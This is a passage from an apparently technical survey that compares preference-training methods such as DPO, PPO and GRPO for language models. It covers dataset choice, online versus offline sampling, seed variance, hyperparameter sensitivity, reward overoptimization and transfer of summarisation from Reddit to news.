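*Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports experiments that changed one component of preference training at a time. The researchers started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model based on Llama 2, and averaged scores over six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The SFT model scored 56.8.

| Change | Average score | Difference |
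|---|---|---|
| From the worst to the best of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 | +9.5 |
| From DPO to PPO, averaged over five datasets | varies by dataset | +0.7 |
| From a 13-billion to a 70-billion-parameter reward model, with PPO | 62.2 to 62.8 | +0.6 |
| Adding mathematics and coding prompts to PPO training | 62.8 to 62.4 | −0.4 |

When the researchers gave both methods the same labelled pairs, PPO scored 0.1 to 1.2 points higher on each of the five datasets. The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of method. Some datasets left the model worse than before preference training. The best was UltraFeedback, whose labels average separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

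The average difference between PPO and DPO is small because larger differences partly cancel. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. Averaged over five datasets, PPO led by 2.3 points in safety, almost entirely because of Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, the methods were within 0.7 points in safety. When the researchers repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B, PPO scored 64.9 and DPO 64.1, although they describe DPO as better in their text.

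A better reward model helped much less in PPO training than in choosing among sampled responses. When the researchers used reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, the 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the score on long-form tasks by 10.3 points and the 13-billion-parameter one raised it by 5.8. After PPO training, the larger model's advantage was only 0.6 points, and most of that came from the school mathematics test GSM8K.

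With GSM8K's training prompts and a large reward model, PPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62%. But with the 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, PPO did worse on GSM8K when it used mathematics prompts than when it used UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers suspect that this reward model scored responses to unfamiliar prompts inaccurately. A reward model trained on Reddit might have the same problem with news articles.

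### Fresh responses without PPO

PPO's lead over offline DPO could come from its policy-gradient loss or from its fresh responses. To separate the two, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained with the IPO loss both offline and online, without PPO. They used four datasets, including the Reddit summaries. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judges and relabelled every stored pair. The offline version trained on those pairs. The online version sampled two responses from the current policy, and a smaller preference model trained on the stored pairs chose between them.

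The researchers compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. For both the online and offline versions, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the policy drifted further. The online version generally had the higher win rate at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, most clearly on the summaries and on a helpfulness dataset. Poor offline tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths offline but only one setting online, although earlier work had tuned that setting extensively for summarisation.

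To find the cause, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run had generated and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. On three of the four datasets, training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, even though the policy saw the same prompts, responses and labels. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, the shuffled pairs came close to the online result. Slight shuffling generally did no harm. The order seems to matter because each pair in an online run compares responses that the policy is likely to write at that point in training.

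Much better responses didn't help either. The researchers had the finished online policies write new pairs, relabelled these with the large preference model and used them for offline training, but the resulting policy was only slightly better than the SFT model. Offline training improved when the stored responses resembled what the starting policy would write. For a team with labels from Reddit, this suggests that pairs close to the policy's own style may be more useful than pairs of excellent summaries in a different style.

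Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, compared with about half or less for online policies, yet they wrote worse responses. This supports the earlier argument for judging models by win rate instead of ranking accuracy. Larger policies didn't close the gap, but the experiments used T5 models, most with 770 million parameters. The researchers tested them on prompts from the training data, so the results show how well each version learned its task but leave performance on new prompts open.

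### From offline to online in steps

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO while varying how often the model that generated DPO's training responses was updated. This model is a copy of the policy, replaced with the latest version after every $s$ training updates. DPO is fully online when $s = 1$ and "semi-online" at larger values of $s$. In offline DPO, the copy is never replaced, so all responses come from the starting model.

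Every version used the same scorer to label responses. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer, and for chat requests, a reward model scored the response. Offline and online DPO therefore differ in the age of the responses but not in the source of the labels. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last two columns of the table show results on two tests of instruction following, judged by GPT-4o, after separate training on chat requests.

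| Training | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On AlpacaEval, switching from offline to online DPO raised the score by 23.4 points, while replacing online DPO with GRPO lowered it by 3.7. GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard, and the difference between the two in mathematics was smaller than the standard errors. With an older GPT-4 judge, online DPO's lead on AlpacaEval was larger, 83.1 to 75.2, so the size of the gap depends on the judge. Even so, generating new responses during training mattered much more than the choice between the two losses.

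The responses didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. In mathematics, DPO did just as well with $s = 100$ as with $s = 1$, so many computers can write responses in parallel without waiting for each update. For chat requests, $s = 100$ was too unstable with the settings used.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tried combining the methods. One version of DPO paired every correct answer with every incorrect one, using the whole group as GRPO does, and a second version added the GRPO loss to the first. Neither changed the results substantially. This result fits the earlier derivation, in which GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards reduces to comparisons of pairs. They used a slightly simplified GRPO that subtracted the group's mean reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation.

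These results seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, whose iterative DPO made models worse at programming, but differences between the two procedures could explain this. Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the base model and, if none was correct, used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. The policy may almost never write such a solution itself. For their semi-online DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues used only problems with both a correct and an incorrect answer, and they refreshed the responses at least every 100 updates.

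### When fresh responses make a difference

Sampling new responses helps less if the starting policy already produces good ones often. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), using artificial preferences about length that let them measure success exactly. In one task, the best response was the shortest possible, which the starting policy rarely produced. In another, the best length was 203, the average in the data, so good responses were already common.

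The researchers controlled freshness by changing how many responses PPO sampled at a time. Each update used 64 responses. If PPO sampled 64, every update used new ones, but if it sampled 256, the fourth update used responses from a policy three updates old. When the reward favoured short responses, smaller and fresher batches led to shorter text in fewer updates. When it favoured average length, freshness made almost no difference. In a third task, the researchers again rewarded brevity but skewed the preference data towards very short responses, unlike those of the starting policy. Fresh samples then had a larger advantage in the learned reward.

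Training on older responses and reusing responses had different effects. PPO did about as well with eight updates per response as with one, probably because clipping limits the influence of responses that no longer fit the policy. A simpler method, which samples several responses and imitates the best, improved with a second update per response but got worse with many more.

Tajwar and colleagues distinguish between sampling new responses during training and using a "negative gradient", which makes some responses less likely. PPO does both, offline DPO uses only the negative gradient, and SFT on preferred responses does neither. Each feature helped the policy move towards good responses that it rarely produced at first, and combining them helped more than either alone. This explains how offline DPO can beat SFT but still do worse than a method that also samples new responses.

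In the running example, the fresh samples used in online training should therefore help more if the model has learned only from Reddit than if it has also had SFT on news. Without SFT on news, the model may rarely produce good news summaries, so online training has more room to improve it, provided the reward model can recognise good ones. This is an extrapolation from tasks about length, since the experiments didn't test a change of dataset.

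### PPO against GRPO

PPO and GRPO both use fresh responses, so a comparison between them mostly concerns the baseline. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software functions for users who write in Spanish. A model might choose the right function for adding food to an order but fill in "gluten-free bread" where the user wrote "pan sin gluten". The main measure, function-call match, counts a call as correct only if the function and all its arguments are right. At the best checkpoint of each run, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 66.9% with GRPO and 58.4% with PPO.

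The paper isn't consistent about this result. Elsewhere it reports 55.3% for GRPO's best checkpoint with the same reward, and one table lists that figure beside PPO's 58.4%, which would put PPO ahead. The runs with a fixed training budget are a safer guide. In those runs, GRPO led 51.5% to 48.4% when the test shared more functions with the training data, and 42.7% to 37.8% when it shared fewer. The dataset has only 832 turns for training and testing combined, so the 3.1-point lead amounts to fewer than 30 test cases.

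Chauhan and colleagues attribute GRPO's lead to how it scales rewards. Their PPO standardises advantages over a batch of different requests, some much harder than others, while GRPO compares several attempts at the same request. When two calls differ only in the language of one argument, that comparison isolates the difference.

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, trained a single model to imitate the reasoning of several models debating a problem. They trained the policy with either PPO or GRPO, using rewards from a fixed process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. PPO scored higher in six of eight combinations of training and test data, but never by more than 0.7 points. On GSM8K, PPO averaged 53.1% and GRPO 52.6%, a difference of about six of the test's 1,319 questions.

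They attribute PPO's slightly higher scores to its value network, which can give a steadier baseline when the step scores are imperfect. But their formula for PPO's advantage standardises the scores of responses to the same problem, as GRPO does. If the program followed that formula, the value network did not affect the advantages and the two methods were nearly identical, which would explain the tiny difference. The appendix with this formula also describes GRPO as the more accurate method, which contradicts the published scores.

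The two studies differ in more than the algorithm. Luo and colleagues rewarded steps of reasoning and trained on hundreds of thousands of questions. Chauhan and colleagues scored whole function calls, partly with a language model as judge, and had only a few hundred examples. Their reward depended on a few words in each response, which is when comparing attempts at the same request should help most. Neither result supports a general ranking of PPO and GRPO, and neither study's reward came from human preferences between summaries.

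The choice of checkpoint also made a large difference to SFT's score in the tool-use study. Under the fixed budget, SFT scored 40.4%, well below both PPO and GRPO. When the researchers instead used the SFT checkpoint that did best on validation data, it scored 67.4%, slightly above the highest figure reported for GRPO. That 27-point difference is about three times the 8.5-point gap between GRPO (66.9%) and PPO (58.4%).

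## Training stability across seeds, settings and model sizes

Two SFT checkpoints that differ by 27 points are a warning against judging methods by one run each. "Training stability" can refer to several things:

- how often runs fail outright, for instance by producing meaningless text;
- how much the score changes when only the random seed changes, and with it the order of the data and the sampled responses;
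- how much the score changes with settings such as the learning rate or $\beta$;
- whether a ranking of methods at one model size holds at another.

These can come apart. A method might score the same with every seed and still collapse when someone doubles the learning rate.

Failed runs are hard to study because they are seldom published. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) describes some of them, including one in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The benchmarks below report failures but not a failure rate for each method.

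### Seventeen methods on a small Gemma model

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared seventeen methods in more than 3,500 training runs. The runs started from 2-billion-parameter Gemma models and used either the Reddit summaries or the HH-RLHF dialogues. The study tried 27 combinations of settings for each method, using three learning rates, three KL penalty weights and three values of one method-specific setting. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter judge preferred the best version of each method to the SFT model.

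| Method | Summaries (%) | Dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO (online) | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient update, without PPO's clipping. Best-of-N trains the policy to imitate the best of several samples. Spangher and colleagues report that IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N consistently performed best, with PPO behind. Only the summarization results support IPO's place in that group, since on dialogue it did about as well as the SFT model.

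DPO was online in this benchmark, with new preferences collected during training. Its good result therefore agrees with the earlier finding that DPO with fresh responses performs about as well as GRPO, but it isn't evidence about offline DPO.

The win rates are based on 200 prompts, so a win rate of 69% has a standard error of about 3.3 points. GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summaries is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference. PPO's 11-point deficit to DPO is more convincing, at about 2.3 times its standard error.

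The judge was also only about 70% accurate. If its errors were random, PPO's 58% win rate would correspond to a true rate of 70%, and even a policy that people always preferred would win only 70% of comparisons. GRPO's 75% is above that limit, which could be due to sampling noise or to judge errors that favour certain policies. The second explanation is plausible because the judge and the reward model used in training were both Gemma models and may have similar biases.

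PPO may have trailed partly because of the search grid. The only PPO-specific setting it varied was the sampling temperature, so the search didn't cover the implementation details that had improved PPO's results for Xu and colleagues. The grid may also have been too narrow for other methods. For summaries with the learned reward model, 12 of the 16 methods with listed settings did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so an even lower rate might have suited them better.

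The published results cover only the best setting for each method and leave out the spread across the other 26, which limits what so many runs can show about stability. Some runs clearly failed. One model answered a Reddit post by repeating the fragment "increa" over and over, and Spangher and colleagues warn that collapsed models sometimes earned high rewards.

### Rankings from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

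In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes in about 240 runs, all within one software framework, OXRL. The preference pairs came from the models' own solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's test problems. The last column gives the 7-billion-parameter models' accuracy under a flexible scoring rule that accepts answers in other formats.

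| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO (a GRPO variant) | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the GRPO variant led DPO by 8.9 points. At 7 billion, SimPO went from last to first, which Li calls a complete inversion of the ranking. However, the study included no policy-gradient runs at 3 or 7 billion parameters, because each needed two GPUs. The inversion therefore applies only to SFT and the direct methods, and it is unknown whether GRPO would keep its lead at larger sizes.

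The 7-billion-parameter models were also trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In the main comparison, all the weights of the smaller models were trained. Li tested LoRA at 3 billion parameters and found no clear effect, so LoRA is an unlikely cause of the inversion, though nobody trained all the weights at 7 billion parameters.

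The answer format is a better explanation. Under the flexible rule, SimPO drops from first to fourth at 7 billion parameters, DPO leads, and the gap between best and worst narrows from 9.4 points to 4.7. At 3 billion, SFT and DPO both raised the strict score from the starting model's 10.7%, but the flexible score fell from 62.9% to 44.3% after SFT and 42.9% after DPO.

SimPO's poor results on the small models may also come from its settings. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and a target margin of 0.5, so the ratio of margin to $\beta$ was 5. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) reports that SimPO's inventors recommend a ratio of 0.5. At a ratio of 5, the preferred response must be about 148 times as likely per token as the rejected one to reach the target margin. KTO was also at a disadvantage, since it used the same learning rate as DPO and usually needs a higher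 one.

Li then tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on other tasks. The scores of SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and the GRPO variant spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH, a set of competition problems. On three general reasoning tests the spread among the trained models was 0.47 points. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks for transfer. With 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the changes in ranking there are within sampling error. On the general tests, the best trained model beat the starting model by only 0.18 points. GSM8K training barely affected those scores, so there was little effect to compare across methods. Training on Reddit preferences is more likely to change how a model summarises news, so the choice of method could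 matter there.

### How much the seed matters

Li discovered late that changing the seed had no effect on most of the supervised runs. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which orders the training data, uses seed 0 unless the program passes it another, and OXRL didn't. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters therefore scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. After the fix, it scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. Any team that uses DistributedSampler without passing the seed could mistake identical scores for perfect stability.

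With the bug fixed, the GRPO variant seemed no less consistent than DPO. Li reports standard deviations of 0.57 points for the GRPO variant and 0.61 for DPO, but calculated them with different formulas. Dividing by the number of runs minus one for every method gives 0.57 for the GRPO variant, 0.75 for DPO, 0.27 for IPO and about 2.2 for KTO and SimPO. Standard deviations estimated from three runs can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

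A separate experiment trained DPO and 19 other direct methods on the same task with five seeds each. ORPO had the highest average accuracy (53.9%) and the lowest standard deviation (0.60 points), compared with 49.8% and 2.27 points for DPO. Li says that 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses in all five runs, apparently because of the same bug. Yet every method's accuracy varied, which is puzzling because identical training followed by deterministic answers should have given identical accuracy.

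Li claims that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. This can't be right if the standard deviation is 2.27. For two methods with standard deviation $s$ and a true difference $\Delta$, the number of runs each method needs for that chance, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With $s = 2.27$ and $\Delta = 1$, this gives 81 runs per method. Five runs would detect a one-point difference only about one time in ten. For five runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, it would have to be about 4.6 points, or nearly 8 under the stricter threshold Li applied to correct for 19 comparisons.

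None of the 19 alternatives beat DPO at the strict threshold, but this doesn't establish that ORPO and DPO are equally good. ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points, and a study of this size would usually fail to detect a real lead that large. GRPO's 8.9-point lead over DPO is large enough to be convincing even if DPO's standard deviation really is 2.27.

Other work suggests that accuracy after policy-gradient training is fairly repeatable. In *QLPO* (2026), GRPO's accuracy over three seeds had standard deviations of 0.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for a 3-billion-parameter one. These figures are averages over five benchmarks, which smooths out some variation. Response length was less repeatable, with a standard deviation of about 12% of the average. In *MLToolBench* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter agent trained by reinforcement learning scored 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% across three runs.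 All three started from the same SFT checkpoint, so the spread excludes any variation from SFT.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar papers usually quote. That error bar accounts only for the limited number of test questions.

### Learning rates and KL weights

Benchmarks usually compare methods at their best settings, but few teams can run a search wide enough to find those settings. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked what a team with a limited search should expect. They compared DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length. They trained Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF and tested it on HH-RLHF prompts, so the results also reflect a change of dataset.

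At their best settings, the three methods earned nearly equal scores from a separate reward model. DPO's best model beat SimPO's in 47.5% of comparisons, but when Ahrabian and colleagues compared the 75th-percentile models from each method's runs, DPO won only 44.3%. DPO's performance dropped faster as the settings moved away from the best ones, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model. The experiment didn't include a policy-gradient method, so it doesn't show whether PPO or GRPO would have been easier to tune.

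$\beta$ seems to matter more when the preference pairs are noisy. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model judged its own solutions, often without being able to tell good from bad. DPO with the common value $\beta = 0.1$ solved 5.06% of problems on the first try. The best configuration, with $\beta = 5$, solved 13.56%, still fewer than SFT. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest differences across values of $\beta$ and learning rates. Its pairs contained little noise because each matched a correct label with an incorrect one. If noise is the reason for the different results, it makes sense to try larger values of $\beta$ with pseudo-labels for news than with human labels.

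ORPO's published learning rate also transfers poorly. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) found that the recommended $8 \times 10^{-6}$ significantly harmed mathematical reasoning, and that ORPO performed best at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a sixteenth of that rate. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* lists rates between $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for ORPO in four set-ups. ORPO's default settings may therefore not suit a new dataset, even though its results in OXRL were consistent across seeds.

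### Training past the peak

A policy can get worse while its training objective still improves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judges to label the training data for a second, imperfect one. Optimising the policy too far against the second model could lower the policy's score from the first.

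DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$. As the policy moved away from the reference, its win rate first rose and then fell. The curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results:

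$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If $a/b$ were 3, for example, performance would peak at a divergence of about 55 and lose its whole gain by about 400.

With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data, or about 23,000 of the 92,000 pairs in the Reddit dataset. The 1-billion-parameter model started to decline almost immediately, while larger models were less affected. IPO was less prone to this decline and showed little or none at 6.9 billion parameters, which fits its fixed target for the gap between log-ratios.

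Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the stored pairs constraining the policy too weakly, as in the earlier three-response example. It can occur even when judges disagree. If the data contain both $y_1 \succ y_2$ and $y_2 \succ y_1$, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the two responses have equal log-ratios, even if almost all the probability goes to a third response.

For DPO, the usual training statistics, such as the loss and the share of pairs ranked correctly, had little relation to the win rate. To find the peak win rate, a team has to sample responses at intervals during training and judge them. For the team in the running example, those responses should be news summaries, because the win rate may peak at a different point on news than on Reddit.

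### Length, difficulty and entropy in GRPO

Two of GRPO's failure modes come from its formula. One is a length bias, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) shows is caused by averaging the loss over each response's tokens. If two bad responses both have an advantage of −1, and one has 50 tokens and the other 200, each token's share is −0.02 in the short response and −0.005 in the long one. The policy can therefore reduce the per-token penalty on bad responses by making them longer. Among good responses, the same division favours short ones.

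The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the earlier example with groups of 16, a question had a weight of 0.5 when half the responses were correct and 0.24 when only one was. Without the division, these weights would be 0.25 and 0.059. GRPO therefore gives the hard question about half the weight of the evenly split one, instead of about a quarter. Very easy questions gain relative weight in the same way.

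Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. When they used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, accuracy held steady and incorrect responses became much shorter. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that removing the length bias did not change its performance trends. The fix seems to save tokens more than it raises accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found the length bias in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined.

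Entropy collapse is more serious. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University saw entropy drop quickly in early runs with plain PPO and GRPO, until the responses in some groups were nearly identical.

They attribute this to clipping. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive to raise it further disappears, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Their remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. A rare token that rose to the limit in ten successive rounds would go from 0.01 to about 0.06 with the old limit and about 0.12 with the new one.

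DAPO also skips questions on which every response is right or every response is wrong, weights all tokens equally regardless of response length, and changes how it treats responses that run past the length limit. The researchers added these changes one at a time to GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
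| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring truncated responses | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for excess length | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + skipping all-right and all-wrong questions | 50 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, more than Clip-Higher added. The researchers averaged scores over 32 attempts at each problem, but this doesn't remove variation between training runs. The total gain of 20 points is much harder to attribute to chance than any of the small individual gains.

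*Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that Clip-Higher helps retain entropy during long training. *Part I* (2025), which examines common reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, notes that practitioners lack guidance on when to use Clip-Higher and how high to set its limit. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) adds that the older remedy, an entropy bonus in the loss, doesn't work consistently in large language models.

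Most of these results come from training on math problems whose answers can be checked automatically. DAPO drops the KL penalty because a correctness check is hard to exploit and a reasoning model may need to move far from its starting point. A team that scores news summaries with a reward model trained on Reddit needs the penalty, which also slows the loss of entropy. This team would rarely have a reason to skip groups in which every output gets the same reward, because learned rewards seldom tie exactly. The length bias would remain and could encourage long, poor summaries.

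### Is DPO stable and PPO unstable?

Practitioners often choose DPO because they regard it as stable and PPO as fragile. DPO has fewer components that can fail, and it runs on ordinary supervised-learning software.

Small changes to the loss can make policy-gradient runs fail badly. In OXRL, a GRPO variant called CISPO scored 0.15% at 0.5 billion parameters and 5.23% at 1.5 billion, far below the untrained models. Clipping affected 73% to 85% of its updates, and its KL divergence became undefined. The top-ranked variant at 1.5 billion parameters used the same framework, data and learning rate. Direct methods also had problems. The loss of SPPO, a relative of DPO, climbed to 84, although the resulting model still scored higher than standard DPO on average. When Xu and colleagues used offline DPO for programming, the model ended up producing meaningless output.

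The usual view that direct preference methods are more stable than policy-gradient methods has less support on the other measures. In the few studies that repeated runs with different seeds, GRPO's scores varied no more than DPO's, and none of those studies repeated PPO runs. DPO's results worsened quickly as its settings moved away from the best ones, and its quality could peak long before training ended. PPO's reputation for instability comes more from its sensitivity to implementation details than from measured variation between otherwise identical runs.

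DPO's clearest practical advantage is that repeated runs take little compute. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li needed about 0.33 GPU-hours for a DPO run and 2.8 for a run of the GRPO variant. A team could use the compute for one GRPO model to train eight DPO models with different seeds and settings, then keep the one that summarises news best. That could make up for much of DPO's sensitivity, but only if the team can reliably judge the summaries.

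## A five-method study of transfer between datasets

The running example of Reddit labels and news articles comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who trained models with all five methods on one dataset and tested them on another. They conclude that the choice of adaptation data matters more than the choice of method. This is mainly because of pseudo-labelling. They also conclude that policy-gradient methods transfer better between datasets than direct preference methods, but this conclusion depends on judging transfer by the generalisation gap. Among the models trained without pseudo-labels, the one that performed best on news used DPO.

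### Three tasks and two models

| Task | Source dataset | Target dataset | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Reddit posts | News articles | Win rate against the dataset's own summary |
| Advice | Engineering questions on Reddit | Cooking questions on Reddit | Win rate against the reply that Reddit users preferred |
| Safety | Requests about cybercrime | Requests about violence and physical harm | Safety score from OpenAI's automated moderation service |

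For each task, the researchers trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, that had been pretrained but not preference-trained. They included OLMo because its developers document its pretraining text, which makes it easier to check whether the model had already seen the test material. Every run used LoRA and one pass through the data. All five methods started from an SFT model, and the researchers also ran the three direct methods without SFT.

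A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the teacher for pseudo-labelling. It wrote three responses to each target prompt, each for a separate pair. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the summaries and advice and received the two responses in random order.

Without further training, OLMo did much better than Llama on news. Llama won 44.97% of comparisons on Reddit but only 15.96% on news, while OLMo won 41.78% on Reddit and 39.14% on news.

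### Similar news scores, very different gaps

These are Llama's summarisation results when both SFT and preference training used only Reddit data:

| Method | Reddit (%) | News (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 |
| ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 |
| PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |

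DPO's gap is more than eight times GRPO's. Of the 28.0-point difference, 27.3 points come from DPO's higher score on Reddit and only 0.7 from its lower score on news. Karouzos and colleagues take the difference as a sign that offline methods over-specialise while GRPO prevents it, but DPO, GRPO and PPO are effectively tied on news. The three finished within 1.6 points of each other, and even with 1,000 test articles, each win rate would have a standard error of about 1.6 points.

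DPO raised the SFT model's win rate by 30 points on Reddit, the dataset it had labels for, and by 22 points on news. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to unfamiliar data, where over-specialising would normally make a model worse.

PPO's negative gap is harder to interpret. Compared with the SFT model it started from, PPO gained 23.6 points on news and lost 15.3 on Reddit, the dataset whose preferences it was supposed to learn. The researchers attribute the gap partly to forgetting caused by unstable training, rather than to a general skill at summarising. A team that needs only news summaries could accept the loss on Reddit. But since PPO got worse on Reddit, the Reddit preferences probably didn't cause all of its gain on news. Some of that gain may come from learning to write an orderly summary, since SFT on Reddit alone had already more than doubled the base model's news score.

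The direct methods' scores on news differed by up to 23 points. ORPO scored slightly lower than SFT alone, and KTO scored seven points lower than DPO. Knowing a method's family therefore wouldn't have helped much in predicting its news score.

Skipping SFT changed the order of the direct methods. Without it, DPO scored 85.17% on Reddit and 38.29% on news, KTO 79.00% and 41.00%, and ORPO 64.22% and 47.60%. Compared with its results after SFT, DPO lost about 5 points on Reddit but 20 on news. ORPO scored 12 points higher on news without a separate SFT stage, which fits its design as a single-stage method. KTO's gap between Reddit and news was 38.00 points without SFT, and the researchers compare this figure with the gaps of DPO and ORPO models that did have SFT. With SFT, KTO's gap was 29.96 points.

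### OLMo gives a different ranking

The next table gives the win rate on news for every method and every choice of adaptation data. In each cell, the first number is for Llama and the second for OLMo.

| Method | Source only | Mixed SFT | Target SFT | Pseudo-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 36.1 / 39.0 | 57.3 / 40.4 | 54.9 / 38.2 | 83.4 / 70.5 |
| DPO | 58.1 / 41.7 | 68.5 / 66.9 | 56.8 / 60.4 | 78.5 / 72.3 |
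| KTO | 51.1 / 39.6 | 55.4 / 62.1 | 56.4 / 58.7 | 83.0 / 70.2 |
| ORPO | 35.3 / 54.0 | 57.0 / 56.6 | 57.1 / 43.7 | 82.4 / 71.5 |
| PPO | 59.7 / 41.7 | 58.1 / 42.9 | 60.1 / 43.0 | 61.4 / 60.9 |
| GRPO | 58.8 / 42.8 | 60.7 / 55.9 | 63.1 / 52.1 | 80.2 / 68.9 |

With only Reddit data, ORPO was the worst method on Llama and the best on OLMo, where it led the others by at least 11 points. After mixed SFT, all three direct methods beat both policy-gradient methods on OLMo, although ORPO's lead over GRPO was less than a point. On Llama, GRPO and PPO beat KTO and ORPO in the same setting.

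Without pseudo-labels, SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries followed by DPO on the Reddit pairs gave the best result for both models. It reached 68.5% on Llama and 66.9% on OLMo, while the best policy-gradient method, GRPO, reached 63.1% and 55.9%.

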